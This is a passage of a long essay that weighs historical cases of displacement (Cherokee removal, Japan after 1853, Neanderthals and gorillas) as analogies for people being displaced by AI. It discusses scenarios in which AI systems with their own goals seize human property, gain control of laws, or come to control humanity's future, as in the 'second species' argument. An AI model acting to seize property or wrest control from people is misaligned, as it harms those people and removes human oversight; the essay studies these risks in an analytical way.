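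*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay on LessWrong, anticipates this problem. It gives two reasons for Hanson's view that don't depend on kindness. Conspirators risk punishment while they recruit a majority, and many potential recruits would fear becoming the next victims. But both reasons weaken when an obvious line divides the victims from everyone else, because robbing that group can look like a special case. The essay therefore warns against separate laws for people and AI, and expresses the hope that there will be so many kinds of machines and human-machine combinations that no clear line exists.

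Assadi argues that Jackson's policy was irrational because it gave other Native nations good reason to distrust the United States and made later wars worse. Removal was also expensive. Congress set aside $500,000 for it in 1830, and the war to remove the Seminoles from Florida cost at least $30 million. But taxpayers and soldiers bore most of the burden while planters and lottery winners got the land, so the policy could be bad for the country and still profitable for the people who pushed for it.

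The same could be true of AI systems, unless other AIs stopped the ones that wanted to steal. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, suggests that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of seizing some human property, and that each seizure would make the next more likely. Even without that effect, the chance that at least one of 100 independent systems would seize property is about 39% (1 − 0.995^100). Assadi finds this scenario somewhat concerning, but thinks AIs might police one another to protect the whole system, as he says the United States should have policed the settlers.

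Even the policy Assadi prefers took most of the land. He says in the AXRP interview that Native farmers might have needed a tenth of it, and that Jefferson would have got the rest through a "semi-coerced" sale. Assadi does not call this just. He claims that the stronger side rarely takes everything, which may be right, but people could keep a tenth of what they have and still consider the loss a catastrophe.

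### Does sharing a legal system help?

Assadi's main reply is that people and AI would develop within one property system, while settlers and Native nations met as strangers. The evidence on whether sharing a system protects the weaker side is mixed:

- In 1832 a treaty gave Creek families private plots in Alabama that they could keep or sell. Speculators took many of them through forged or fraudulent sales, officials did little about it, and soldiers forced most Creeks west in 1836.
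- Some Cherokees in North Carolina lived outside the nation's territory, on land that a white merchant, William Holland Thomas, bought for them in his own name. They were able to stay, although his debts later nearly cost them the land. Their descendants are part of today's Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians.
- In 1975 a federal court ruled that the 1790 ban on private purchases also protected the Passamaquoddy in Maine, whose land Massachusetts had bought in 1794 without federal approval. The ruling cast doubt on titles to more than half of Maine. In 1980 Congress settled the claims of the state's Native nations for $81.5 million.

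Private title did not help the Creeks because no one would enforce it. The other two cases support Assadi. Taking the land in North Carolina would have meant challenging a white man's deed, and white landowners in Maine could not be sure of their own property until the Native claims were settled. Property law protected the weaker side best when ignoring that side's rights would have put the stronger side's titles at risk.

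Even a rule that applies to everyone can take land from a weaker group. In 1984 the Supreme Court let Hawaii force large landowners to sell to their tenants. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, the ruling most affected the Bishop Trust, which held royal lands for the benefit of Native Hawaiians.

Assadi considers Tasmania the clearest case in which taking everything was rational. He compares the Tasmanians to people from half a million years ago, but having fewer tools did not make them an earlier kind of human, and they killed more than 200 colonists in the war of the 1820s and early 1830s. He says negotiation was impossible because they had no authorities to negotiate with. But the colonial government did negotiate, sending George Augustus Robinson to persuade the survivors to move to Flinders Island. In 1846 some of them petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they had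 come under an agreement and not as prisoners. Assadi also told AXRP that the Tasmanians are "basically extinct", but thousands of Aboriginal Tasmanians today trace their descent from women who survived, many through families on the Bass Strait islands.

### People write today's laws

Supporters of the property argument can reply that people have a large advantage over the Cherokees. Human legislatures write the laws that govern AI, and human judges and police enforce them. Aboriginal Australians, by contrast, had no say in the law that treated their country as empty.

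This reply is strong as long as it stays true. But Native nations once set many of the terms too. Early colonists bought land because they had to, and the rules changed after the balance of power shifted. Assadi expects AIs to own most of the world's property eventually, whatever people do, because they will earn more and invest it. Large owners have often gained influence over the law, as Lancashire mill owners did over Indian tariffs. If AIs did the same, people could lose control of the rules without anyone breaking them.

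For now, companies have more of that influence than AI systems do. An article in Startup Daily accuses large technology firms of "digital colonialism" for taking data without consent. On that view, the dispute is still between groups of people, who can settle it with a vote or a lawsuit.

### Would AI want the land?

AI also does not inherently need farmland. Data centres and power plants use land, but so far not much. A data centre that drew a steady gigawatt entirely from solar panels, which on average produce about a quarter of their maximum output, would need 4 gigawatts of panels. At 5 to 10 acres per megawatt, these would cover 20,000 to 40,000 acres. A hundred such centres would need 2 to 4 million acres, less than half a per cent of American farmland.

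That makes a conflict over land on the American scale seem remote, and nuclear or gas plants would need much less space. But after only about eight doublings, the solar panels would cover as much land as all American farms. Whether demand grows that much depends on how much computing AI's users, or AI systems with their own goals, would be willing to pay for.

Competition for energy could hurt people much sooner, and it could do so legally. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson considers the fear that other people's richer descendants will outbid one's own for scarce things such as houses with a sea view. If AI made more important things like electricity and food expensive, people who owned land or power plants could sell at a good price, as Hanson's retirees would, but people with only their wages could be priced out. Under the Dawes Act, many Native families lost their plots through legal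 sales and tax bills, so a law against theft would not have prevented those losses.

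## Japan after 1853

Japan also faced outsiders with far better weapons, but it kept its land and its government. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy brought four warships to the entrance of Edo Bay, near what is now Tokyo. He threatened to march on the capital if officials refused a letter from the US president. By 1905 Japan's navy was strong enough to destroy a Russian fleet.

### The unequal treaties

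For more than two centuries the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers, had let in almost no Europeans except a few Dutch traders at Nagasaki. Abe Masahiro, the shogun's chief minister, saw no way to resist Perry and took the unusual step of asking the country's regional lords for advice. Of the 61 whose answers are known, 19 wanted to accept the American demands and 19 wanted to refuse. Most of the others were vague or suggested giving way temporarily.

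Perry returned in February 1854 with eight ships and 1,600 men, and the Japanese government gave in. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Commodore Matthew C. Perry and the Opening of Japan*, the treaty of 31 March allowed American ships to get supplies at two ports and committed Japan to helping shipwrecked American sailors.

Treaties signed from 1858 onward went much further. Foreigners accused of crimes in Japan were tried by their own consuls instead of Japanese courts, a privilege called extraterritoriality. Japan also lost the right to set its own tariffs. Historians call these treaties unequal because Japan got no matching rights abroad.

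The shogun's opponents at first wanted to expel the foreigners. Two powerful domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, attacked foreigners or their ships, and in 1863 and 1864 Western warships shelled both in return. The domains' leaders concluded that they could not win with the weapons they had. They bought Western rifles and steamships and used them against the shogun. In 1868 they took power in the name of the young Emperor Meiji, in what is known as the Meiji Restoration.

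### Buying, hiring and translating

The new leaders abolished the domains in 1871, made schooling compulsory in 1872 and introduced conscription in 1873. They modelled the navy on Britain's and the army first on France's and then on Germany's. New law codes, based largely on French and German ones, gave Western governments less reason to insist on their own courts. Britain agreed in 1894 to give up extraterritoriality, other powers followed, and the practice ended in 1899. Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911.

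Copying industry was harder. Perry's gifts had included a small working locomotive and two telegraph instruments, but Japanese had no words for most of what an engineer would need to explain about them. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) gives the example of Ishikawa Masatatsu, who founded Japan's first cotton-spinning mill. His lord had an English book on spinning that Ishikawa could not read, and someone first had to translate it into Dutch, which took a year. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after the lord hired him.

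The government paid for dictionaries to solve this problem. Translators built new terms from Chinese characters that educated readers already knew, so the telegraph became *denshin*, or "electric message". Using library catalogues, Juhász and colleagues counted only eight Western technical books translated into Japanese before 1860, and 608 by 1900. Of the translators working between 1870 and 1885 whose careers could be traced, 74% were government employees, probably because a private publisher could not stop rivals from paraphrasing a translation.

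Some skills are hard to learn from a book, so the government also hired 2,400 foreigners as teachers and advisers and sent students abroad. A new land tax helped pay for all this. By 1884 Japan was collecting eight times as much tax per person as China.

Juhász and colleagues argue that the translations were decisive for industrial growth. To estimate how much each industry could gain from British methods, they measured how closely the wording of its manuals matched that of British patents. Japanese industries with a closer match grew faster, but only from about 1890, once the books were available. They found a similar pattern in countries where people spoke English, French, German or Italian, the languages of most technical books in 1870, but not, on average, in other countries.

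This is good evidence that written knowledge helped, but schooling could also explain the timing. A child who started school at six in 1872 turned 20 in 1886, just as the books were arriving. Japan probably needed both, since people had to be able to read the manuals to use them.

### How far Japan had caught up by 1905

In February 1904 Japan attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur, in Manchuria, and in May 1905 it destroyed a second fleet that had sailed from the Baltic to relieve the first. The peace treaty gave Japan control of southern Manchuria's railway and half of Sakhalin. Japan was the first Asian country in modern history to defeat a European great power in a major war.

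In some industries the catch-up was almost complete. Manufactured goods rose from about a quarter of Japan's exports in 1883 to around 60% by 1896. By 1910 its cotton mills produced 96 to 98% as much per unit of capital as British mills did, while Chinese mills managed 66 to 79%. (This measure flatters countries with low wages, where a mill can afford to put more workers on each machine.)

Average incomes had hardly caught up at all. The table gives Japan's output per person as a percentage of other countries', from Broadberry, Fukao and Settsu (2025), in *How did Japan catch-up with the West?*

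| Compared with | 1874 | 1890 | 1909 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 29.9% | 29.1% | 32.5% |
| United States | 41.4% | 34.4% | 29.2% |
| Western Europe | 44.5% | 44.3% | 43.5% |

Output per person in Japan grew by 45% between 1874 and 1909, but American output grew much faster. Japan defeated Russia in a war during this period, even though its economy was falling further behind that of the United States, which had sent Perry.

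Japan's victory over Russia is less surprising given where the two countries started. Broadberry and colleagues estimate that Japan was about a third richer in the 1870s than economists used to think, which puts its output per person in 1870 slightly above Russia's. Japan also concentrated its spending on what it needed for war. British shipyards had built all six battleships it had when the war began, and it borrowed heavily in London and New York to keep fighting. To defend itself, Japan only had to be strong enough in one region against an enemy fighting far from home, which took less than matching the West in general.

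### Why no one colonised Japan

Japanese manufacturing took off only in the 1880s, thirty years after Perry arrived, so industry can't explain how Japan stayed independent until then. Siam (now Thailand) stayed independent with far less industry, though it gave up large territories to France and Britain. Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion in 1896 with mostly imported weapons, and lost its independence only from 1936 to 1941, when Italy occupied it.

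Rivalry among the Western powers probably did more to protect Japan in the early years. Nisei Veterans Legacy's *Early Diplomacy* explains that Perry's treaty contained a most-favoured-nation clause, which gave the United States any concession that Japan later made to another country. Other powers obtained similar clauses. By 1859, according to the Asian Art Museum, Britain, France, the Netherlands, Russia and the United States had trading relations with Japan. None of them could easily take Japan without quarrelling with the others. When Russian sailors began building a base on the island of Tsushima in 1861, British warships made them leave.

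Japan kept its independence partly because the Western powers had limited aims there, mainly trade and supplies for their ships, and had other wars to fight. Britain was putting down a rebellion in India in 1857 and fighting China until 1860, and the United States had its civil war from 1861 to 1865. Japan also had more than 30 million people and little spare farmland, so it had no room for the kind of settlement that cost Indigenous peoples their land in North America and Australia. Rivalry among the powers does not explain Japan's independence by itself, since European rivals in Africa agreed on how to divide the continent.

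Japan had a warning too. Britain's defeat of China in the First Opium War of 1839–42 alarmed Japanese scholars such as Sakuma Shōzan, who began planning how to acquire Western science. In 1844 the Dutch king wrote to urge Japan to open up before someone forced it to. But the government did little until Perry arrived. China had experienced the defeat itself, yet its reforms achieved less than Japan's, which suggests that a warning helps only those who can act on it.

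That points to the state and its people, but both explanations are easy to overstate. The shogun had never fully controlled the lords, and Japan got a truly central government only in 1871. In 1874, 40% of boys and 15% of girls were in school, which was a useful start, and by 1890 the figures were 91% and 72%. So literacy was partly a result of the reforms as well as a cause of them.

Japan's rulers may have helped their country most by refusing to bring foreign powers into their civil war. France supported the shogun, and some British officials sympathised with his enemies. But when the last shogun was losing in early 1868, he turned down French offers of help and gave up, which kept the war fairly short. The Tlaxcalans, by contrast, had brought Cortés into their war with the Aztecs. Luck and rivalry among foreign powers gave Japan time, and its government used that time well because it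 could raise taxes and agree on a policy.

### Who lost

Many people in Japan were displaced, though the country itself was not. The samurai, a hereditary warrior class who with their families made up about one in twenty of the population, lost their monopoly on bearing arms when the government introduced conscription. In 1876 the government banned them from wearing swords in public and replaced their stipends with bonds, which left many much poorer. The next year, Satsuma samurai rebelled under Saigō Takamori, who had helped bring the new government to power, and an army made up largely of commoners defeated them. Other samurai did well as officials, teachers and businessmen.

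Farmers paid most of the new taxes, and some rioted against conscription. Broadberry and colleagues find that Japan's success as an exporter depended on slow growth in workers' real wages as well as on better productivity.

Catching up with the Western powers protected Japan from displacement, but it also gave Japan the means to displace others, and people outside its old borders lost the most. The government opened Hokkaido to Japanese settlers and took the land of the island's Indigenous people, the Ainu. In 1876, 22 years after Perry's treaty, Japan used warships to impose an unequal treaty on Korea that gave Japanese citizens extraterritoriality. It annexed the Ryukyu Islands in 1879, Taiwan in 1895 and Korea in 1910, and its invasion of China in the 1930s and 1940s killed many millions of people.

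### Perry and the Musket Wars in the AI debate

In *The AI messiah*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people discuss risks from AI, Briggs (2022) compared worries about AI to religious prophecy. People have often predicted that a godlike being will come, perhaps soon, and bring heaven on earth to those who prepare and ruin to those who don't. Such predictions have always been wrong, so he gave the AI version almost no weight.

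One reader replied that the prophecies were the wrong comparison. In 1519 an Aztec official might have dismissed reports of strangers in giant boats because priests were always predicting disaster, and he would have been badly wrong. A second reader agreed that the Aztec example fitted the threat, but found it harder to name a case where the right preparation led to anything like heaven. The closest example he could suggest was Perry's 1853 expedition to Japan.

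Japan's case is a weak match for that half of the prophecy, given who suffered for the country's success, but it is more useful as evidence about timing. Japan did most of its preparing after the stronger party had arrived, which was possible because Perry wanted a treaty rather than the country. People who hope to adapt to advanced AI after it appears would need similar luck, or some way to limit what the AI can do while they adapt.

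The first reader also raised the Musket Wars as a case where people could respond to contact with Europeans. Māori in New Zealand began buying muskets from European traders in the early 1800s. From 1818 Hongi Hika, a chief of the Ngāpuhi people in the far north, used them to raid groups who had none. He put captives to work preparing flax, which he traded for more muskets. Other groups had to arm themselves to survive, and by the 1840s the fighting had killed between 20,000 and 40,000 people. In 1835 two Māori groups invaded the Chatham Islands and killed or enslaved the Moriori, who had renounced war.

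The reader saw this as a discouraging precedent for an AI arms race, because each group had good reason to buy muskets even though Māori as a whole were worse off. That seems right, and Briggs was not disputing it. He replied that he wanted to point out how messianic the AI argument sounds, not to talk anyone out of it. The comparison shows that competition can make a useful tool disastrous, but not how likely AI is to become that powerful.

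Muskets later helped Māori resist the British. In the New Zealand Wars of 1845–72, about 5,000 Māori fought a force of British troops, colonists and Māori allies that peaked at 18,000. The colonial government still confiscated 16,000 square kilometres of land. Māori could buy guns but could not manufacture them or stop settlers from arriving.

### An advantage that people could learn

Japan could catch up because the West's advantage lay in ships, machines, laws and skills, which Japanese people could buy, copy or learn. Competing Western firms and governments were willing to sell them the equipment and teach them the skills.

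The follower must also learn faster than the leader advances. Suppose a country is 40 years behind and masters three years' worth of the leader's methods each year, while the leader moves ahead by one. The gap shrinks by two years each year and closes in 20. If the leader speeds up to five years' worth of progress a year, the follower falls two years further behind every year, despite learning as fast as before. The countries Japan learned from advanced slowly by this standard. Japanese engineering students in the 1870s and 1880s mostly read British textbooks from the middle of the century, and what they learned was still useful.

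A country or company that is behind in AI today is in a position somewhat like Japan's after 1853. It can hire researchers, study published methods and buy chips if suppliers will sell them. Japan's history gives some grounds for hope that it can catch up, provided the leaders don't extend their lead too quickly.

Japan's foreign teachers had no natural advantage over their students, who eventually took over their jobs. A person competing with AI for work is in a different position. An accountant who learns to use AI may become much more productive, but no training will let her read a thousand pages in a few seconds or make ten thousand copies of herself. She can benefit from the AI's speed only while her contribution is still worth paying for.

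Whether people could use AI to defend themselves depends on who controls it. A Japanese admiral did not need to match a battleship's strength to use it, because his crew controlled its guns. If people control AI in the same way, they can benefit from its speed without being as fast themselves. But an AI with its own goals would be more like a foreign adviser. Japan's government could safely depend on 2,400 foreign advisers because it had its own army, could end their contracts and was training their replacements.

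## Neanderthals and other apes

Gorillas can't learn from people the way Japanese people could learn from Western engineers and officers, and gorillas' survival now depends largely on what people do with their forests. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, bases a warning about AI on this, which he calls the "gorilla problem": if people control what happens to gorillas because people are more intelligent, a more intelligent AI could control what happens to people.

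Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, quotes a 1951 lecture in which the computing pioneer Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" and eventually take control. Richard Ngo later made a version of this argument in *AGI safety from first principles*, calling it the "second species" argument because people might become only the second most powerful species on Earth. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers it the most succinct argument for AI risk, though he says it is "very far from airtight".

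The argument has three premises:

1. Intelligence decides which of two species controls the other.
2. People became dominant through a kind of intelligence that AI could have more of.
3. People will build AI that is more intelligent than they are.

The conclusion is that such an AI could control the future of people, as people control the future of gorillas. Ngo adds two conditions, because a very intelligent AI could still do as it was told. The AI would have to pursue large-scale goals of its own, and those goals would have to conflict with what people want.

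Being more intelligent doesn't require being better at everything. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits, and that this does nothing to protect them.

Whether people will build such an AI is a question about technology, but the past can test the other two premises.

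### What happened to the Neanderthals

People differ from gorillas in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference mattered. Neanderthals were much closer to modern humans (*Homo sapiens*). They evolved in Europe and western Asia about 400,000 years ago and had brains about as large as ours. According to Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals?*, they made sophisticated tools, buried their dead and may have made art. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading across Europe from Africa and the Middle East.

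*A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) sorts the explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance into four groups: competition, small population, climate and interbreeding. More than one may be right.

Of the explanations for the Neanderthals' replacement, competition best fits the gorilla problem. Modern humans may have hunted better, eaten a wider range of food or cooperated in larger groups. Around the time of the replacement, tools in Europe became more complex, art became more common and the population grew. But Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, warn against assuming that these changes caused the replacement. In the Middle East, the two groups' tools from shortly before the replacement are indistinguishable. The full set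 of new tools and art reached most other regions only 10,000 to 20,000 years later. The innovations may instead have come from moving into new country and meeting other people.

The Neanderthal population was also small, perhaps only a few thousand people, though some estimates go up to 70,000. A population of a few thousand can die out through bad luck, such as a run of early deaths or too few girls. Two genetic studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much trouble the last Neanderthals were in. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* used mitochondrial DNA, which passes only from mothers to children, and found that nearly all late European Neanderthals descended from one group that spread out from south-western France about 65,000 years ago. Cosimo Posth, the senior researcher, told Live Science (*Major disruption in Neanderthal history*) that their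 low genetic diversity might have made them less able to survive later shocks.

The other study examined DNA from 27 Neanderthals who lived in Belgium and France shortly before their species' extinction. The DNA showed almost no mating between close relatives, as Day (2026) reports in *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*. Harmful mutations had not significantly increased either, according to *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, although a modest increase could have gone unnoticed with so few good genomes. The two studies' results are compatible, because a population can descend from a small group and still avoid inbreeding if its bands stay in contact. But they make it less likely that inbreeding caused Neanderthals to die out everywhere.

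Climate probably contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction but was not enough by itself. Posth thinks the cold period beginning about 75,000 years ago killed off the Neanderthals of northern Europe, but others survived it and spread again. Anthropology.net's *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026) describes a computer model of Europe between 55,000 and 27,000 years ago. In the model, climate rarely wiped out the Neanderthals unless the incoming modern human population grew large.

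Neanderthals and modern humans certainly interbred. Most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa get about 1 to 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, and different people carry different pieces. But we can't tell from this percentage how the Neanderthals disappeared. If 5,000 Neanderthals had joined 245,000 modern humans on equal terms, the descendants of the combined group would have about 2% Neanderthal DNA. Interbreeding in a few early encounters, followed by the extinction of every other Neanderthal, could have left the same share.

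### Replacement without an advantage

Kolodny and Feldman asked whether modern humans needed any advantage at all. They built a neutral model, in which neither side is better at surviving, and ran it on a computer:

1. Europe has a fixed number of territories, each occupied by a Neanderthal band. Modern humans occupy all the territories in Africa.
2. At each step, one band chosen at random dies out.
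3. A copy of another band from the same region, also chosen at random, takes over its territory. Its species makes no difference.
4. Now and then a band from Africa reaches Europe. It may be the one that fills the empty territory. If not, it dies out.
5. The simulation runs until only one species is left.

If migration runs only out of Africa, modern humans always take over Europe eventually, however rare the migrants are. Suppose Europe has 100 territories. A modern human band that occupies one has the same chance as any other band, 1 in 100, that its descendants will eventually occupy all of them. If each band's descendants either take over or die out before the next band arrives, the chance that modern humans have taken over is 63% after 100 arrivals (1 − 0.99^100) and more than 99% after 500.

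If modern humans died out in Europe, others could come from Africa to replace them, but Neanderthals had no outside population to draw on. They were like a gambler playing a fair game against a casino with unlimited money, where only the gambler can go broke.

Archaeologists have found no good evidence that Neanderthals moved into Africa, but Kolodny and Feldman also tested migration in both directions. A larger population then has two advantages, because it sends out more migrants and those migrants have fewer residents to replace. If Africa had twice as many bands as Europe and each band was equally likely to send migrants, modern humans would be roughly four times as likely to replace Neanderthals as to be replaced by them. If Africa had ten times as many bands, Neanderthals would have about a 10% chance of replacing modern humans, even if equal numbers of migrants went each way.

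Replacement by chance is slow, so the model also requires enough time for it to happen while the two species overlapped. Kolodny and Feldman assume an overlap of 12,000 years. With 5,000 people in bands of 50, they would reject the model only if a territory changed hands less than once in about 500 years. But some researchers put the overlap in Europe at only 5,000 to 6,000 years. By the same arithmetic, territories would then have had to change hands about every 200 years, which is harder to take for granted because nobody has measured the real rate.

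The model could still be false even though it passed this test. Kolodny and Feldman think each species probably had some advantages, and they don't claim that the two were equal. They also assume that modern humans were more numerous and kept migrating. If better tools or closer cooperation made the larger population and continued migration possible, then those advantages indirectly caused the replacement.

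Still, the model shows that the replacement of Neanderthals does not by itself prove that modern humans were superior. Modern humans may have been more intelligent, more numerous or simply joined by more newcomers. So the best-studied replacement of one human population by another gives little support to the premise that intelligence decides such outcomes.

If modern humans could replace Neanderthals without being more intelligent, AI might not need superior intelligence to displace people either. A company can keep supplying copies of a system after earlier ones fail, much as migrants kept arriving from Africa. But replacement by chance took thousands of years in the model, so an AI that displaced people within decades would need some real advantage, such as lower cost.

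### Could interbreeding have done it?

Kolodny and Feldman left out interbreeding for simplicity. Amadei and colleagues included it and, like Kolodny and Feldman, gave neither side an advantage. In their model, small groups of modern humans repeatedly join Neanderthal communities and have children there. If newcomers replace a fraction *x* of a community each time, the Neanderthal share of its genes after *j* rounds is (1 − *x*)^*j*.

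Suppose that once every 150 years, modern humans replace two of every 30 adults of reproductive age in a Neanderthal community. After 77 rounds, or about 11,500 years, only 0.5% of the community's genes are still Neanderthal. At any given gene, 99% of people then have two modern human copies. Neanderthals could therefore disappear as a separate people through interbreeding, without dying out.

Some such result is mathematically inevitable if genes flow only one way and newcomers never stop arriving, but DNA from late Neanderthals suggests that it did not happen in several places. One who lived in Croatia about 40,000 years ago had only about 2% modern human ancestry, less than a Siberian Neanderthal from 80,000 years earlier. Playtech's *Nu erau condamnați genetic* reports that the late Neanderthals from Belgium and France show no trace of recent modern human ancestors, although modern humans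 had already reached Europe.

Amadei and colleagues reply that mixing was probably uneven, and that anyone still recognisable as a Neanderthal at that date would have come from an isolated group. That is possible, but it makes their explanation hard to test, because any unmixed community would count as an exception. For now, the lack of known mixed communities seems a serious problem for it.

### Intelligence or culture?

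*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, and for most of that time people were too few and too poorly equipped to threaten gorillas everywhere. Someone born 50,000 years ago was probably about as intelligent as someone born today, but had no rifle or chainsaw. People gained this power mainly through cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that each generation inherits and adds to.

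Two examples show how much people depend on learning from others. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but were far better at learning from others. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of hunger and exhaustion at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people had long known how to find and prepare food. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

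The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* that because people's intellectual abilities depend so much on culture, an AI relying on processing power alone is unlikely to outdo them intellectually. But culture and inborn ability are hard to separate. *Limits to Learning*, a forum post about AGI, points out that human bodies evolved to fit human culture, for example by losing muscle strength once tools did some of the work. Gorillas have lived near people for a very long time without acquiring human technology, so the ability to build on what others know must depend partly on the brain. Most plausibly, people needed unusual brains to start accumulating culture, which then produced most of their power.

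If individual intelligence had been the main cause, the greatest danger would come from a single very intelligent AI, and researchers could look for it by testing one system at a time. If culture and cooperation mattered more, one brilliant AI might be as helpless as Burke and Wills. A large group of less brilliant systems that learned from one another could then be more dangerous, and tests of a single system could miss it.

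The cultural explanation is less reassuring than it seems, because AI can learn from what people have written instead of building a culture from nothing. Russell expects every general-purpose system to have access to all human knowledge and skills. Ngo expects copying and cultural learning among AIs to be important in taking them beyond human level. A company can copy a trained system in minutes, whereas educating a person to adulthood takes about twenty years.

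Levy accepts that AIs could have a culture, but he thinks this would give them a reason to look after people. Groups reason better when their members think differently, so AIs would benefit from human contributions. This would protect people only while their contributions were worth more than their upkeep. AIs might also get enough variety by training some systems differently from others, or by consulting a few thousand people rather than billions.

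### Mutualism, avoidance and indifference

Other opponents of the second species argument accept that AI may become much more powerful than people but doubt that it would use its power against them. They point out that unequal species often settle into one of three relationships:

- Mutualism, in which both benefit. People could wipe out bees but protect them because bees pollinate crops. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away.
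- Avoidance, in which conflict costs more than it is worth. Swimmers stay away from jellyfish instead of trying to exterminate them.
- Indifference. People hardly ever think about most plankton.

On this view, greater ability makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as destruction, so it gives no reason to expect destruction more often. Communication could also help people and AI cooperate. Katja Grace has argued that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't talk to them, whereas people and AI can talk to each other.

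These examples show that a more powerful species doesn't always destroy a weaker one. But most of them involve species that want different things, and outcomes among close competitors have been worse. Within the past 100,000 years, modern humans shared the world with Neanderthals, Denisovans and the small-bodied people of Flores, and only modern humans are left. The neutral model is a reason not to credit modern humans' survival to their intelligence, but the others still disappeared. How much AI would compete with people depends on whether it needed the same energy and land.

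Indifference also becomes more dangerous as the indifferent side grows more powerful. Both species of gorilla are critically endangered, mainly because of hunting, disease and the clearing of forests, although nobody planned to get rid of them. People with stone tools could ignore gorillas without doing them much harm, but people now destroy the gorillas' habitat when they clear forests for farms and mines.

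The comparison is also imperfect because people design AI, whereas apes did not design people. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, accepts this but doubts that design would solve everything. He imagines humans who faithfully serve ants by building bridges and killing anteaters. When a disease strikes, the humans let the colonies die because they only do tasks that ants can understand, which excludes medicine.

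Some people who expect a peaceful outcome include domestication in it, since an AI might keep people as people keep cats. That would avoid extinction, but it would not answer the second species argument, which concludes that people could lose control of their future. Mountain gorillas have increased from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000 because governments and charities protect them. They are doing better than other gorillas, but people still decide how much forest they have.

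## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Gorillas depend on people who have no use for their labour and give them no say in decisions. Few of the other displaced parties were in such a weak position, which helps explain why the eight cases ended so differently. In the table, "rival" means the machine, competitor or society that displaced each party.

| Case | What was displaced | One task or nearly all? | Other work or places to go | Who owned the gains | Political leverage | Time taken | How it ended |
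|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American horses | Haulage and farm work | Nearly all, in stages | Almost none in the end | Farmers, manufacturers, buyers | None | 15 years in towns, 40 on farms | About 90% fewer farm horses |
| Spinners and weavers | Hand spinning, then hand weaving | One task at a time | Few jobs nearby, fewer in India | Mill owners and cloth buyers | Little in Britain, almost none in India | About 60 years for British spinning, 40 for weaving | Both trades died in Britain, but weaving survived in India |
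| Operators and bootmakers | Connecting local calls, making boots by hand | One task or craft | Yes for most newcomers | Employers and customers | Some, through unions and later votes | Minutes in each city for operators, up to 60 years for boots | No mass unemployment, but many operators did worse |
| American factory towns | Manufacturing jobs | Some industries | Yes, but few workers moved | Shoppers, importers, Chinese firms and workers | Votes, but little help | About 20 years | Jobs returned, mostly for other people |
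| Spanish and Portuguese conquests | Government, ports, sea trade | Rule, but not labour | Little | The conquerors and some allies | Some for allies | 2 years in Mexico, 40 in Peru, 5 in the Indian Ocean | Colonial rule |
| Indigenous land | Land and self-government | Nearly all, since settlers brought their own labour | Ever less land | Settlers and governments | Treaties and courts, often ignored | More than a century | Most land lost, some since regained |
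| Japan | Some legal and tariff powers, samurai privileges | Neither | Yes, for many samurai | Mostly Japan's state and firms | Its own government | About 50 years to regain the powers | Independence, then an empire |
| Neanderthals and other apes | Territory | Nearly all for Neanderthals | Almost none | Modern humans | None for apes | Thousands of years for Neanderthals | Neanderthals extinct, gorillas endangered |

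### Where the losses were worst

Outcomes were worst where the displaced party had labour nobody wanted, no say in the rules, and nowhere else to go. American farm horses met all three conditions by the 1950s, whereas bootmakers met none. Native nations and Aboriginal Australians came close wherever settlers had grown strong enough to ignore treaties.

This is plausibly because people whose labour is wanted can refuse to work, people with a vote can demand a share of the gains, and people who can leave don't have to accept whatever terms they are offered. Someone who loses one of these forms of leverage can still use the others.

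Ownership follows a similar pattern. Japan is the only case in which the threatened party ended up owning much of the new technology itself, and the only one in which it came out stronger. (Its farmers and its neighbours might describe the result differently.)

The effect of speed is less consistent across the cases. Slow change protected bootmakers because their trade could shrink through retirement. It did much less for Native nations, since a people still needs land after its older members die.

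### Cases that fit badly

The Spanish wanted Indigenous labour in Mexico and Peru, and the results for Indigenous people were still catastrophic. Epidemics and forced labour each caused part of the damage. As the history of slavery also shows, being needed protects people only if they are free to refuse the work.

Having somewhere else to go can also work against people. The land west of the Mississippi made it easier for Congress to present the Cherokees' removal as an exchange of land.

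Workers in American factory towns could vote but got little help, while many Indian hand weavers kept working despite having almost no political power. Neanderthals hardly fit the comparison, because they had no employers and may have disappeared partly by chance.

Eight cases are also too few to separate the causes. Even if each of the five columns from scope to time had only two possible answers, there would be 32 combinations, and the table could cover at most eight of them. The conditions tend to occur together, since people whose labour nobody wants often lack political power too.

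Comparisons within a case are better evidence than comparisons between cases. Lawrence and Lowell were similar towns that switched to dial telephones at different times. Britain and India faced the same spinning machines under very different governments, although they differed in many other ways.

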